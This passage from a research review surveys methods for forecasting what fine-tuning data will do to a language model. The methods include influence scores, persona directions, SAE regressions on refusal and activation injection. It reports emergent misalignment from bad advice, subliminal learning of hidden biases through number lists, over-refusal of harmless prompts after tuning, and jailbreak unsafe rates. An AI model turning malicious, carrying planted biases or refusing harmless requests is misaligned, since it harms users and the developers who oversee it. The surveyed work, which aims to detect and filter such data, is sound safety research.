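Even a successful test would apply only to a narrow kind of fine-tuning, because every task in the study has a one-token answer. This keeps the attribution score simple, since it covers only one prediction. Answers in a dataset of conversations are hundreds of tokens long, and different mechanisms may matter at different points in an answer. Many conversational prompts also have no obvious corrupted version. Chen and colleagues describe extending the method to longer answers as an open problem.

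### Whether a trial run counts as "before training"

The trial run takes place before the main run and has about one three-hundredth as many steps. A team can still change the dataset after seeing the forecast, so for most practical purposes the forecast comes before training. Because it needs the trial run, the forecast requires slightly more than the dataset and base model. With 60 examples, the trial run may be only a few optimiser steps, and a team could compute the first step without updating the model, as Nadaf did for insecure code.

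Research on predicting benchmark scores draws the line in a similar place. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, count a prediction as made in advance if it uses information from before training or from its very early stages. They divide the expected squared error of the best possible prediction into two parts:

error after c trial steps = floor + B · c^(−α).

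The floor is the uncertainty that would remain even after watching the whole run. The other part shrinks as the trial run gets longer, at a rate that depends on α. If B is 8, it falls to 0.08 after 100 steps when α is 1, but only to about 2.5 when α is 0.25.

To estimate these quantities, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models 1,500 times for each task and length of trial. For sentiment classification, α was large, so facts about the model and dataset were nearly enough for a prediction, and a longer trial added little. For arithmetic word problems, performance often stalled before improving, so reliable predictions needed a much longer trial. On tasks with noisy labels, the floor was so high that trials of any length helped little. If mechanisms follow the same pattern as scores, a few steps on 1 per cent of the data might be enough to forecast the circuit for a simple task, but not for one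 that the model learns late.

Chen and colleagues varied the amount of trial data for the John and Mary task. Overlap with the fine-tuned model rose as they reduced the trial data from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, and fell only when they used one or two examples. They argue that a small weight change leaves more room to explore different values of K. Another possible explanation is that longer trials move the weights further, so multiplying by the same K overshoots. In that case, the result is consistent with this framework, in which a longer trial can only add information, but extrapolating in a straight line with a fixed range of K fails to use that information.

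*TuneAhead* reports more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a predictor that estimates their scores from 24 measurements. Fourteen of these, such as the share of near-duplicates and the probability the base model assigns to the text, require no training. The other ten come from a trial run of 100 steps. On 370 runs held back for testing, the typical error on a broad knowledge benchmark was 3.50 percentage points with the fourteen alone, 3.38 with the ten alone and 1.47 with all 24. Extending the trial to 200 steps made almost no difference.

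So a trial run adds information, but in *TuneAhead* a forecast made without any training was nearly as good as one from the trial run alone. Chen and colleagues do not separate these two sources in the same way, because they have no forecast that uses the dataset without a trial run. A natural one to add would be a forecast based on the first optimiser step, computed from the whole dataset.

*TuneAhead* also learned from finished runs how early measurements relate to final results, but warns that the relationship may not transfer to a new base model. With 400 runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a predictor trained for that model had a typical error of 5.02 points. A team could similarly forecast mechanisms by training a predictor on many pairs of trial runs and final circuits instead of assuming a linear relationship. This would require finding a circuit in every finished model, with enough repeated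 measurements to keep noise from hiding the differences between datasets.

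## Scoring training examples against concepts inside the model

The forecasts for Mistral-7B covered only tasks with one-token answers. Many changes that worry developers, such as a model turning malicious or refusing harmless requests, appear in long, open-ended answers, and nobody has identified a full circuit for them. In 2026, two research groups therefore scored training examples against other internal targets. One used an activation direction that corresponds to a concept, and the other used a set of SAE features that together predict a behaviour.

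### Emergent misalignment

The first group tested its scores on emergent misalignment, the effect Nadaf studied with insecure code, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model harmful in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when one of their models advocated enslaving humans. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or financial advice has the same effect, but fine-tuning on harmless versions of those datasets does not. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the result, which makes it a demanding test for any method of predicting a dataset's effects.

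A leading explanation is that the base model already contains directions for different characters, or personas, and that bad examples amplify the malicious ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this on four open models, comparing versions tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice with versions tuned on good advice from the same field. When asked unrelated questions, the models tuned on bad advice gave misaligned answers between 17 and 35 per cent of the time, and those tuned on good advice almost never did. The bad advice made features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation more active, and features for refusal and safety less active. Most of the features whose activation changed most had no clear connection with alignment. But when they amplified a single jailbreak-persona feature in a well-behaved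 version of Gemma 3 27B, 62 per cent of its answers were misaligned, a higher rate than fine-tuning had produced in any of the models.

### Influence on a direction

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses such a direction as the target of an influence function. Ordinary influence functions start from a particular answer and often retrieve training text that shares its incidental content. One test answer recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The ordinary method linked it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, with an "evil" direction as its target, linked it to data about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

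Let a(t) be the model's activations at one layer on a test text t, and let v be the direction. The concept's activation is f_v(t) = v · a(t), and its influence score follows from the general formula:

I_v(z) = −∇f_v(t) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Kowal and colleagues show how two much cheaper scores relate to this one. They first write both gradients in terms of activations. If J(x) contains the derivatives of the activations on x with respect to the weights, and g(z) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the activations, the chain rule gives

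∇f_v(t) = J(t)ᵀ v and ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀ g(z).

The second equation leaves out weights above the chosen layer, which cannot affect f_v.

**Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix.** The score becomes

I_v(z) ≈ −vᵀ K g(z), where K = J(t) J(z)ᵀ.

This discards the curvature correction.

**Replace K with the identity matrix.** K is a kernel that describes how far a weight change made for the training text carries over to the test text. Without it,

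I_v(z) ≈ −v · g(z),

and the test text has dropped out of the formula altogether. A single linear layer shows what this costs. If the layer multiplies its input u by a weight matrix, K is exactly (u_t · u_z) times the identity, where u_t and u_z are the inputs for the test and training texts. Suppose −v · g(z) is 2 for example A and 1 for example B, but the inputs' dot products with the test input are 0.1 and 0.8. The effects on the test text are then 0.2 and 0.8, so B matters more. The simplified score puts A first.

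**Replace the loss gradient with a difference in activations.** Training moves the activations against g(z), towards whatever makes the training answer y more probable. In place of −g(z), Kowal and colleagues put the difference between the activations on y and those on y′, the answer that the model itself would give to the same prompt x. (They omit the minus sign from these formulas, but without it the substitution points the wrong way.) The result is the projection difference, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues had proposed in *Persona Vectors* (2025):

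v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

This step relies on a plausible substitution rather than a derivation. It gives the right result when an example matches the model's own answer, because the example scores zero and training on it would change the model little. But when a model reads a villain's speech, its activations may represent villainy even if training it to write that speech would not strengthen the villainy direction.

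**Drop the model's own answer.** This leaves the vector filter, v · a(x, y), which saves the time needed to generate y′ but loses the baseline. If example A has an activation of 5.0 along v and the model's own answer has 4.8, A would teach the model almost nothing new. Example B, with 3.0 against 0.5, would teach it much more. The vector filter prefers A, and the projection difference prefers B by 2.5 to 0.2. (Researchers have also ranked preference pairs with scores of this kind.)

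Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 examples:

| Score | What it requires | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | Gradients and inverse curvature | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Gradients and inverse curvature | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Activations on the training answers and the model's own answers | 142 |
| Vector filter | Activations on the training answers | 57 |

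The first two times leave out the computation of the inverse curvature, so the real gap is wider.

### Filtering the data and training again

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues used four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad: extreme political opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice, and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture with LoRA for one epoch. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for two traits, evil and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily). The researchers ranked the examples by each score, removed those at the top or the bottom, and trained again.

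Removing the top-ranked examples generally lowered the trait, and training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make a model much more evil than training on the full dataset. Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the whole insecure-code mixture and roughly ten times that after training on a selected part of it. Concept Influence separated the data better than ordinary influence functions did across the datasets and traits.

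The scores that take little compute did well when the bad examples resembled the trait. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. For evil, the projection difference was less reliable on the mathematics mistakes, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely on them. A wrong sum does not seem evil, so its activation along the evil direction is probably low, whatever effect it has on the model in training. Forecasters most need help with this kind of data, because it is easy to guess that more obvious examples, such as advice to skip insulin, might do harm.

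The researchers also tried the scores on Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by people, of which 2 to 3 per cent is toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent of examples that the vector filter rated safest also raised the benchmark score to 67, but raised the evil score only to 0.8. The vector filter, which needs the least compute, did best here, although even the full data raised the evil score by less than 2 points on a scale of 100.

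The half-harmless mixtures make these tests easier than they look, because a method can do well by separating harmless examples from harmful ones without identifying which harmful examples do the most damage. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) includes experiments on a half-and-half mixture, and WildGuard, an ordinary safety classifier, separated the two halves almost perfectly.

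Their main experiment removed this shortcut by using only bad advice. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with 12 runs for each version of the data. About 45 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed that share. Removing the fifth with the highest influence lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the fifth with the lowest influence raised it to nearly 55 per cent. Using WildGuard's scores to choose which examples to remove had much less effect.

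Paulo and colleagues then divided the ranked examples into ten equal groups and trained on each group separately. Misalignment tended to rise with influence across the whole range. Compared with training on a random tenth of the examples, misalignment was about 20 percentage points lower for the lowest-influence group and about 20 points higher for the highest. This is good evidence that influence scores can grade examples as well as pick out a few extreme ones. They computed influence on the tuned model's own answers, weighted by how misaligned a judge found them, so the result supports influence rankings in general more than the use of a concept direction.

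### Which scores a team can compute before training

Kowal and colleagues computed their gradient-based scores on the fine-tuned model. Their test texts were also that model's answers, chosen because the judge had rated them highest for the trait. Concept Influence, as they tested it, therefore explains a finished run and helps a team steer the next one. Paulo and colleagues also needed the tuned model. A team could evaluate the same formula at the base weights, but Kowal and colleagues leave the comparison between base and tuned models to future work.

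The projection difference and the vector filter need only the base model and a direction. The direction seems stable enough across training for this use. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona directions taken from early checkpoints of a base model still steered the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. So when Kowal and colleagues filtered data with these two scores and trained again, they were testing rankings that a team could have made before training.

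Another result from Vetter and colleagues is a reason for caution about the vector filter. They ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated the persona features that could induce misalignment. The top documents were full of villains, domination and harmful schemes. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content clearly changed the models' behaviour. The researchers conclude that the structure of the answers or the model-written phrasing is important.

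One possible reason, based on the derivation, is that a web page and a chat answer share little of the computation that K measures, so a weight change that makes the page more probable may not carry over to chat. The vector filter has no K term and gives the page a high score anyway.

### A regression as the target

A single direction is a crude target for a behaviour that depends on many features. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi and colleagues instead summarise refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a regression and ask how each training example would change it. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the model's tenth layer. They kept 75 features whose average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts, of which 25 were more active on harmful prompts and 50 on harmless ones.

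Let X be a table of these 75 activations on several thousand test prompts, and let Y be the log-probability that the model begins its reply with "I can't". Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large coefficients, gives one coefficient per feature:

W = U⁻¹ XᵀY, where U = XᵀX + λI.

A positive coefficient means the feature predicts refusal. Habibi and colleagues call W a symbolic policy, but it is a statistical summary of the model and not a part of it.

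They then took 200 training examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example they started from the original model, took one gradient step, and measured the changes ΔX and ΔY on the test prompts. To first order, the coefficients change by

ΔW ≈ U⁻¹ [ΔXᵀY − (ΔXᵀX + XᵀΔX) W + XᵀΔY].

The terms with ΔX cover changes in how the model represents the prompts, and the term with ΔY covers changes in how likely it is to refuse them. These two pathways overlap because ΔY comes from the whole model's output, so it includes any effect that the changed features have on refusal.

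With one feature, one prompt and no penalty, the coefficient is Y/X, the log-probability divided by the activation. If the activation is 2 and the log-probability is −20, the coefficient is −10. A training step that raises the log-probability to −19 raises the coefficient to −9.5. A step that instead raises the activation to 2.1 and leaves the log-probability unchanged also raises the coefficient to about −9.5. Habibi and colleagues would describe both as a shift towards refusal, but the second step does not make the model more likely to refuse.

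Separating a training example's effect on a feature's activation from its effect on the refusal probability can explain why two examples change the feature's coefficient differently. One feature responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Refusals of harmful requests moved its coefficient towards refusal more than helpful answers did. Both kinds of example changed the feature's activation about equally, so the difference came from their effect on the refusal probability.

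### Effects on unintended features

Individual examples often moved coefficients that had little to do with their content. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog had its most unusual effect, compared with other examples, on a feature for violent scenes. But it also pushed features for ethnic characterisation and demeaning stereotypes towards refusal, and a feature for copyright questions towards compliance. A refusal to answer a sexual question had its largest effect on a feature for harmless general enquiries. Habibi and colleagues suggest that such an example may be teaching the model to be less informative.

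Some of this spread may come from the regression, which has no intercept (a constant term). Suppose one feature is active only on prompts about violence and another only on prompts about copyright, each with an activation of 1. The log-probability of refusal is −28 on every prompt, so without an intercept both coefficients are −28. If a training step on a violence example raises the log-probability by 1 on every prompt, both coefficients rise to −27, and the example seems to have affected copyright. With an intercept, it would absorb the rise and neither coefficient would change.

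The real regression is similar. Its cut-off between refusal and compliance is about −28 on two of the three main sets of prompts and −26 on the third, and activations are never negative, so large negative coefficients are hard to avoid. Habibi and colleagues interpret the negative coefficients on features for harmful content as gaps in the model's safety behaviour. They have separate evidence for the feature about religious and ethnic groups, since the model refused only 32 per cent of the 50 prompts that activated that feature most, against a baseline of 43 per cent. For other features, the sign may be weaker evidence about the model.

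Vetter and colleagues compare examples with one another, which removes the average shift in each coefficient. But an example that raises refusal everywhere by more than usual would still stand out on many features at once, and nine of the ten most unusual shifts from the warthog example were towards refusal. The sexual question moved the general-enquiry feature by only about half a standard deviation more than the average example did. Spill-over is still likely, since they also found that most of the features that shifted furthest were unrelated to the trait, but the regression is a poor way to measure how much there is.

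### How well the regression describes the model

Attributing a change to the regression is useful only so far as the regression describes the model. Habibi and colleagues tested whether it predicted refusals on prompts they had held back, and compared it with always guessing the more common outcome:

| Test prompts | Regression | Always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |
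| Harmful only | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful only, with equal numbers refused and answered | 63.9% | 50.0% |

The last row shows that the regression has some ability to predict which harmful prompts the model refuses, but it is almost useless on the mixed prompts. In the full collection of 11,000 prompts, the model refused 62.7 per cent of the harmful ones and 1.2 per cent of the harmless ones, so the rule "refused if harmful" would be right about 81 per cent of the time. The regression does much worse than that rule, even though the researchers chose its features to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

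The choice of test prompts also affects the scores. The two harmful-only sets, which share many prompts, produced rankings of the training examples that correlated at 0.86. Their rankings correlated with the mixed set's at 0.63 to 0.72. With sets of only 2,000 prompts, even the average score difference between refusal examples and helpful ones was unstable enough to change sign.

Habibi and colleagues nevertheless used the mixed-prompt scores to filter the training data. An automatic rule flagged 86 examples whose overall influence went the wrong way for their type. Separately, two of the researchers reviewed 48 suspicious refusal examples and flagged those in which no relevant feature among the ten most affected had moved in the right direction. This led them to remove 34 examples. They tuned a model on each version of the data, and a language model judged the start of each reply to 100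 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Their precision and recall figures translate into these counts:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| 86 removed automatically | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| 34 removed after human review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

Compared with training on all the data, human review raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, or nine replies out of 200, and the automatic rule raised it by one reply. Neither model was as accurate as the model before fine-tuning, although both refused far more of the harmful prompts. The model trained on the reviewed data also gave the right choice the highest average probability over 5,000 prompts, at 0.867, compared with 0.843 for all the data and 0.812 before fine-tuning.

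All 34 examples removed after review were refusals, which left 66 refusals and 100 helpful answers. A model trained on that mixture would probably refuse fewer harmless prompts no matter which 34 refusals were removed. The researchers did not test this by removing 34 refusals at random, and they trained each model only once. They present the result as preliminary and call for that comparison and for repeated training runs.

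### From a ranking to a distance

A correct ranking does not give the net effect of a dataset, so these scores would need a separate test of whether they predict how far a direction or feature will move. Neither Kowal and colleagues nor Habibi and colleagues ran one; both groups judged their retrained models by their answers. A simple test would be to record the average activation of the direction or feature on fixed prompts before and after training, and compare the change with the sum of the examples' scores. Habibi and colleagues came close to this, because ΔX is the change in each feature's activation after one step on one example, measured from the model before fine-tuning. They could have added up these changes over the 200 examples and compared the total with the activations of the model tuned on all 200.

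The projection scores would need to be converted before they could be read as amounts of later activation. Each simplification in their derivation changes the scale, and the last substitution holds only up to an unknown factor. A projection difference of 2 doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of later activation, which also depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

Adding up the scores may not work even with the right scale. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, training on a random 5 per cent of the bad advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. The best-chosen 5 per cent produced a misalignment rate of up to 60 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the full dataset. If each example contributed a fixed positive amount, the full dataset would have had the largest effect by far. The examples seem to be largely interchangeable and to add nothing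 beyond the first few hundred.

The scores also depend on the model. Paulo and colleagues' influence scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between runs of the same model with different random seeds. For bad advice about cars, the correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice, some were negative. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than using OLMo's own.

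The training method may matter even more. Nadaf describes a 2026 study in which Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning of all the weights. LoRA moved the activations towards the malicious persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not, and the measured alignment with the persona direction changed sign. A projection score depends only on the data, the base model and the direction, so it gives the same prediction for both runs, and that prediction must be wrong for one of them.

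Even an accurate forecast of how far each feature will move would not be enough to predict how the model's behaviour will change. When Vetter and colleagues steered the features that had shifted most, the size of a feature's shift did not correlate with how much misalignment the feature could cause. A team would also have to measure each feature's effect on the output.

A team that cares only about behaviour may do better without looking inside the model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predict whether fine-tuning on a dataset will significantly increase a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy, on multiple-choice questions. A language model rates how coherently and broadly the dataset pushes towards misbehaviour. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of an increase from these ratings, how often that failure followed earlier fine-tuning runs,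 and how often the base model already shows it. The researchers tested the method on new datasets and stronger models than any it had learned from. About 80 per cent of the time, it gave a higher probability to a case in which the failure emerged than to one in which it did not.

This method doesn't identify any internal mechanism, but unlike the projection scores, it includes a conversion from score to outcome, fitted on finished runs. Researchers could fit a similar conversion for features by recording each dataset's average projection and the later change in the feature's activation over many runs. They would need datasets that change the activation by different amounts, including some that lower it, and separate fits for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

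## Simulating training by injecting a dataset's average activation

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run a dataset through the base model, average the activations, and add that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. They use the answers to predict how the model would behave after fine-tuning on the dataset. Unlike concept scores, which rank training examples against a direction researchers already have, this method starts from the data. They tried it on datasets whose effects are very hard to guess from reading the data.

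### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from training data that never mention it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. A teacher model gets a system prompt such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard answers that contain anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student, usually a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may then say "cat" far more often than before.

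Wang and colleagues used number lists like these for a dataset that makes models prefer pandas. Their datasets for New York City, the UK and Ronald Reagan contain short answers to ordinary requests, such as "AAB" for a rhyme scheme. A teacher model told to love the place or the politician wrote these answers. Draganov and colleagues developed this kind of data and found that it can pass on a bias even to a different family of models.

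A keyword filter and GPT-4o, used as a judge, found nothing in any of the datasets. The keyword result was expected because the data had already passed a keyword filter and a check by people and language models. GPT-4o's prompt included an explanation of subliminal learning and, for the Reagan data, an instruction to look for pro-Reagan signals. But GPT-4o scored answers one at a time, and a single answer such as "AAB" contains almost no evidence.

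The evidence is easier to find in the dataset as a whole. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) turned each answer in similar datasets into a text embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. They subtracted the embeddings of unbiased models' answers to the same prompts, averaged the differences, and looked up the words closest to that average in a large vocabulary. For one dataset with a hidden UK bias, the closest words included "telly", "bloke" and "Mum". The method identified the topic with a Matthews correlation of 0.83 (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) when they had an unbiased copy of the teacher, and 0.46 when they did not know which model the teacher was.

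Language models can also do better than GPT-4o did here. For *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. On 64 datasets of varying difficulty, a frontier model predicted the side effect correctly 86 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for machine-learning researchers and 50 per cent for guessing.

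### How the injection works

Let hᵢ be the base model's activation at one layer on the last token of training example i. The method averages over the n examples,

h̄ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ,

and, when the model reads a test question, replaces its activation a at that layer with

ã = a + αh̄.

Wang and colleagues add the dataset's average activation at every layer, using each layer's own average multiplied by a scaling factor α. These additions build up in the residual stream, which may be why the model stops producing sensible text at fairly small values of α. To measure a bias, they ask the model variants of "What is your favourite animal?", sample ten answers to each, and count how many mention the panda.

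### Why a vector might stand in for training

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason to expect this to work. A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations to push its output towards some trait. The team measured how the teacher's system prompt shifted its average activations, compared with a neutral prompt. Fine-tuning a student on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Adding the student's shift to the original model made it express the teacher's preference much more often, and undoing the shift in the student removed over half of the effect. For data of this kind, training apparently does something close to adding a constant vector.

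In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found similar shifts in models fine-tuned on risky financial advice or on false facts about baking. When they amplified the shift, the models wrote about investments or cakes in reply to unrelated prompts.

Both teams worked with differences between two sets of activations, whereas Wang and colleagues inject a raw average. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, one for "list of numbers" and one for "panda", and the average was (10, 0) for ordinary number lists and (10, 0.5) for the panda teacher's lists. Injecting the panda teacher's average would add 20 times as much "list of numbers" as "panda". Subtracting the ordinary average first would leave (0, 0.5), which a team could scale up much further before the model broke down. Wang and colleagues present skipping this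 subtraction as an advantage, because the method then needs only the training data. They do not check whether their average points in the direction fine-tuning moves the model.

Like the vector filter, the injection doesn't account for the model's current error. Even if a dataset consisted of the base model's own typical answers, the method would inject their average activation at full strength.

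As with projection scores, the forecast is the same however the team trains the model, but the actual effect can depend on the training method. Nief and colleagues tried to pass on a preference for wolves through subliminal learning. The base model named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time. After training with LoRA, the figure was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, subliminal learning disappeared. Blank and colleagues found that it also failed with plain gradient descent, even when the loss fell about as far as with Adam.

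A weight change can also have different effects on different prompts, while the injected vector is the same for all of them. When Nief and colleagues trained the rank-32 student with Qwen's default system prompt and tested it with an empty one, the wolf figure fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent.

Using gradients does not necessarily solve these problems. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) predicted transfer very well in a small digit-classifying network by comparing the student's first update with the teacher's weight change, but found no reliable equivalent for pretrained language models.

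### Forecasts and outcomes

The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each subject, in per cent. The fine-tuning used LoRA at rank 64 for three epochs.

| Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The panda and UK forecasts were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but was only a seventh of the actual rise (12.6 points against 89.0). The panda forecast was almost the same size, at 12.4 points, but the actual change was 16.6. A team could not have told from these forecasts that the Reagan dataset would change the model's answers much more than the panda dataset.

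The forecast for New York was a rise, but the figure fell sharply. A control dataset, with ordinary answers to similar requests, lowered it even further, to 0.8 per cent. The fall therefore probably came from something the two datasets share, perhaps their very short answers, and the hidden bias may have offset a little of it.

Injecting the control data's average activation did not change any of the four rates by more than a threshold the researchers had set. This is some evidence that the other forecasts reflect the hidden biases and not just the format of the data. But the researchers report every change below the threshold as a failed forecast with a value of zero, so readers can't see how close the control data came to the threshold. The control forecast also missed a fall of 75 points for New York.

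They also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to 200 prompts designed to get round its safety training. The rate before fine-tuning was 40.75 per cent.

| Fine-tuning data | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Secure code | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 44.85 | 45.40 |

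All four rates rose, as forecast, but the forecasts ranked both instruction datasets above both code datasets, and the outcome was the reverse. The average error was 4.0 percentage points, hardly better than the 4.2 points from assuming no change. There was less reason to expect the method to work on these models because they had full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues found that students learn steering vectors less reliably under full fine-tuning.

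Results on other models were also mixed. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the panda forecast was 23.2 per cent, but the outcome was 63.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues report that the forecast for New York correctly predicted an increase in that model, and that forecasts for Gemma-3-12b-it were close to the outcomes.

The method saves computation. On one A100 GPU, the panda forecast for Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds and fine-tuning took 2,519. For Gemma, the forecast took 708 seconds and fine-tuning took 7,371.

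### Choosing the scaling factor

The forecasts depend heavily on α. The table shows rates in per cent for Qwen3-14B, with the Reagan average taken over 32 examples.

| α | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Reagan | 3.6 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 18.8 | 21.4 | 3.2 |
| Unsafe, instructions with safety topics | 48.00 | 46.00 | 40.75 | 43.25 | 47.25 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe, instructions without safety topics | 40.35 | 41.00 | 40.75 | 46.90 | 52.10 | 1.10 |

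At α = 3, the model mostly produces repetitive nonsense. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and took "the best result" as the forecast. In an appendix, they describe looking for the largest factor that keeps the text coherent while bringing out the trait as strongly as possible. The safety figures also suggest that they didn't pick the value that came closest to the fine-tuned model, which would have required knowing the outcome they were predicting. For the instructions with safety topics, they report the 47.25 from α = 2, although α = 1 gives 43.25, which is closer to the true 41.85.

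A team could apply that rule before training, but the rule can't forecast a fall. At α = 0, the model gives its starting rate, so the highest rate in the range can never be lower than that. Getting the direction right for pandas, the UK and Reagan is therefore much less impressive, and the method could not have got New York right. As with the extrapolation factor K in the Mistral-7B forecasts, a fairer test would fix α in advance and include datasets that lower the rate.

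Negative values of α are a useful check, because subtracting a vector that points towards a behaviour should reduce that behaviour. Subtracting the Reagan vector does so, but the vector from the instructions with safety topics makes the model less safe whether it is added or subtracted. Part of the forecast loss of safety may reflect disruption of the model's refusals, although a random vector lowered the unsafe rate to 35.68 per cent.

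### Known behaviours and unmixed data

A team can forecast a bias only if it asks about the right topic. The Reagan data would look harmless to a team that asked only about animals, a limitation also raised in the LessWrong post *where do llm values come from*. The word search by Jürß and Liò needs no list of suspected biases, so it could suggest what to ask about. But it identifies only the topic, not whether the data favour or oppose it.

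Every example in the bias datasets came from a biased teacher, and Wang and colleagues did not try mixing in ordinary data. They accept that this made the task easier. With only four of the 8,747 Reagan examples and α = 1, the forecast already rose from 9.4 to 15.6 per cent. If a share p of a dataset is biased, its average is

h̄ = h̄_normal + p (h̄_biased − h̄_normal).

When p is 0.1, the biased part of the vector is a tenth as large, so α would have to be ten times as large to give the same push, but the model already breaks down at α = 3.

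Mixing also weakens the effect of training, but perhaps not as much. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to documents that taught models false facts. Even one ordinary text for every ten documents greatly weakened the constant shift in activations. One model also retained the false facts less well, but two others kept them much better than it did. A mixed dataset might therefore teach a behaviour that no constant vector would reveal.

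### Whether the method identifies a mechanism

To explain why the method works, Wang and colleagues compared the base model's activations on 200 biased and 200 ordinary examples from the New York data. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at any layer into probabilities for the next token. Near the start of a text, the probability of "New York City" was about the same in both groups, but later it was higher in the biased examples. The base model's activations therefore contain a trace of the bias before fine-tuning.

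But Qwen3-14B almost stopped naming New York after fine-tuning, even though the activations contained a trace of it. Finding a concept in the activations is therefore not enough to predict that training will strengthen it. The researchers also note that the unsafe rate varies with α. This shows that the injected vector affects the base model's output, but not that training would produce the same vector.

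The analysis does not identify any head, circuit or feature that becomes stronger. It injects the average activation into every layer at once and compares only the resulting answers with those of the fine-tuned model. The method therefore uses the model's internals to predict behaviour.

Other work on subliminal learning has found more specific targets. Nief and colleagues switched parts of a trained LoRA adapter on and off and traced most of the effect to early MLP layers, at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, but this explains the effect only after training. Blank and colleagues came closer to a forecast because they could have made their measurements before training the student. For 16 animals, they tested how strongly the teacher's vector steered the original model, and this correlated at 0.75 with how often the trained student named the animal. The four animals for which steering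 had no effect did not transfer. This method bases the forecast on a particular direction in the model, but computing that direction requires the teacher's system prompt, which a team with only the dataset would not have.

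## Forecasting what preference data will teach OLMo models

Each hidden-bias dataset in the last set of forecasts had one effect, which the researchers had built in. A developer's own preference dataset mixes hundreds of thousands of pairs from many sources, and nobody knows everything it will change. Most developers keep such data private, but Ai2 publishes the preference pairs, the training recipes and the checkpoints from before and after DPO for its OLMo models, so outside researchers can study them (Ai2, 2026). Three studies from 2026 used this material. One traced a known fault back to the data, and the other two tried to predict changes from the data and the model as it stood before training.

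### Tracing harmful compliance in OLMo 2 7B

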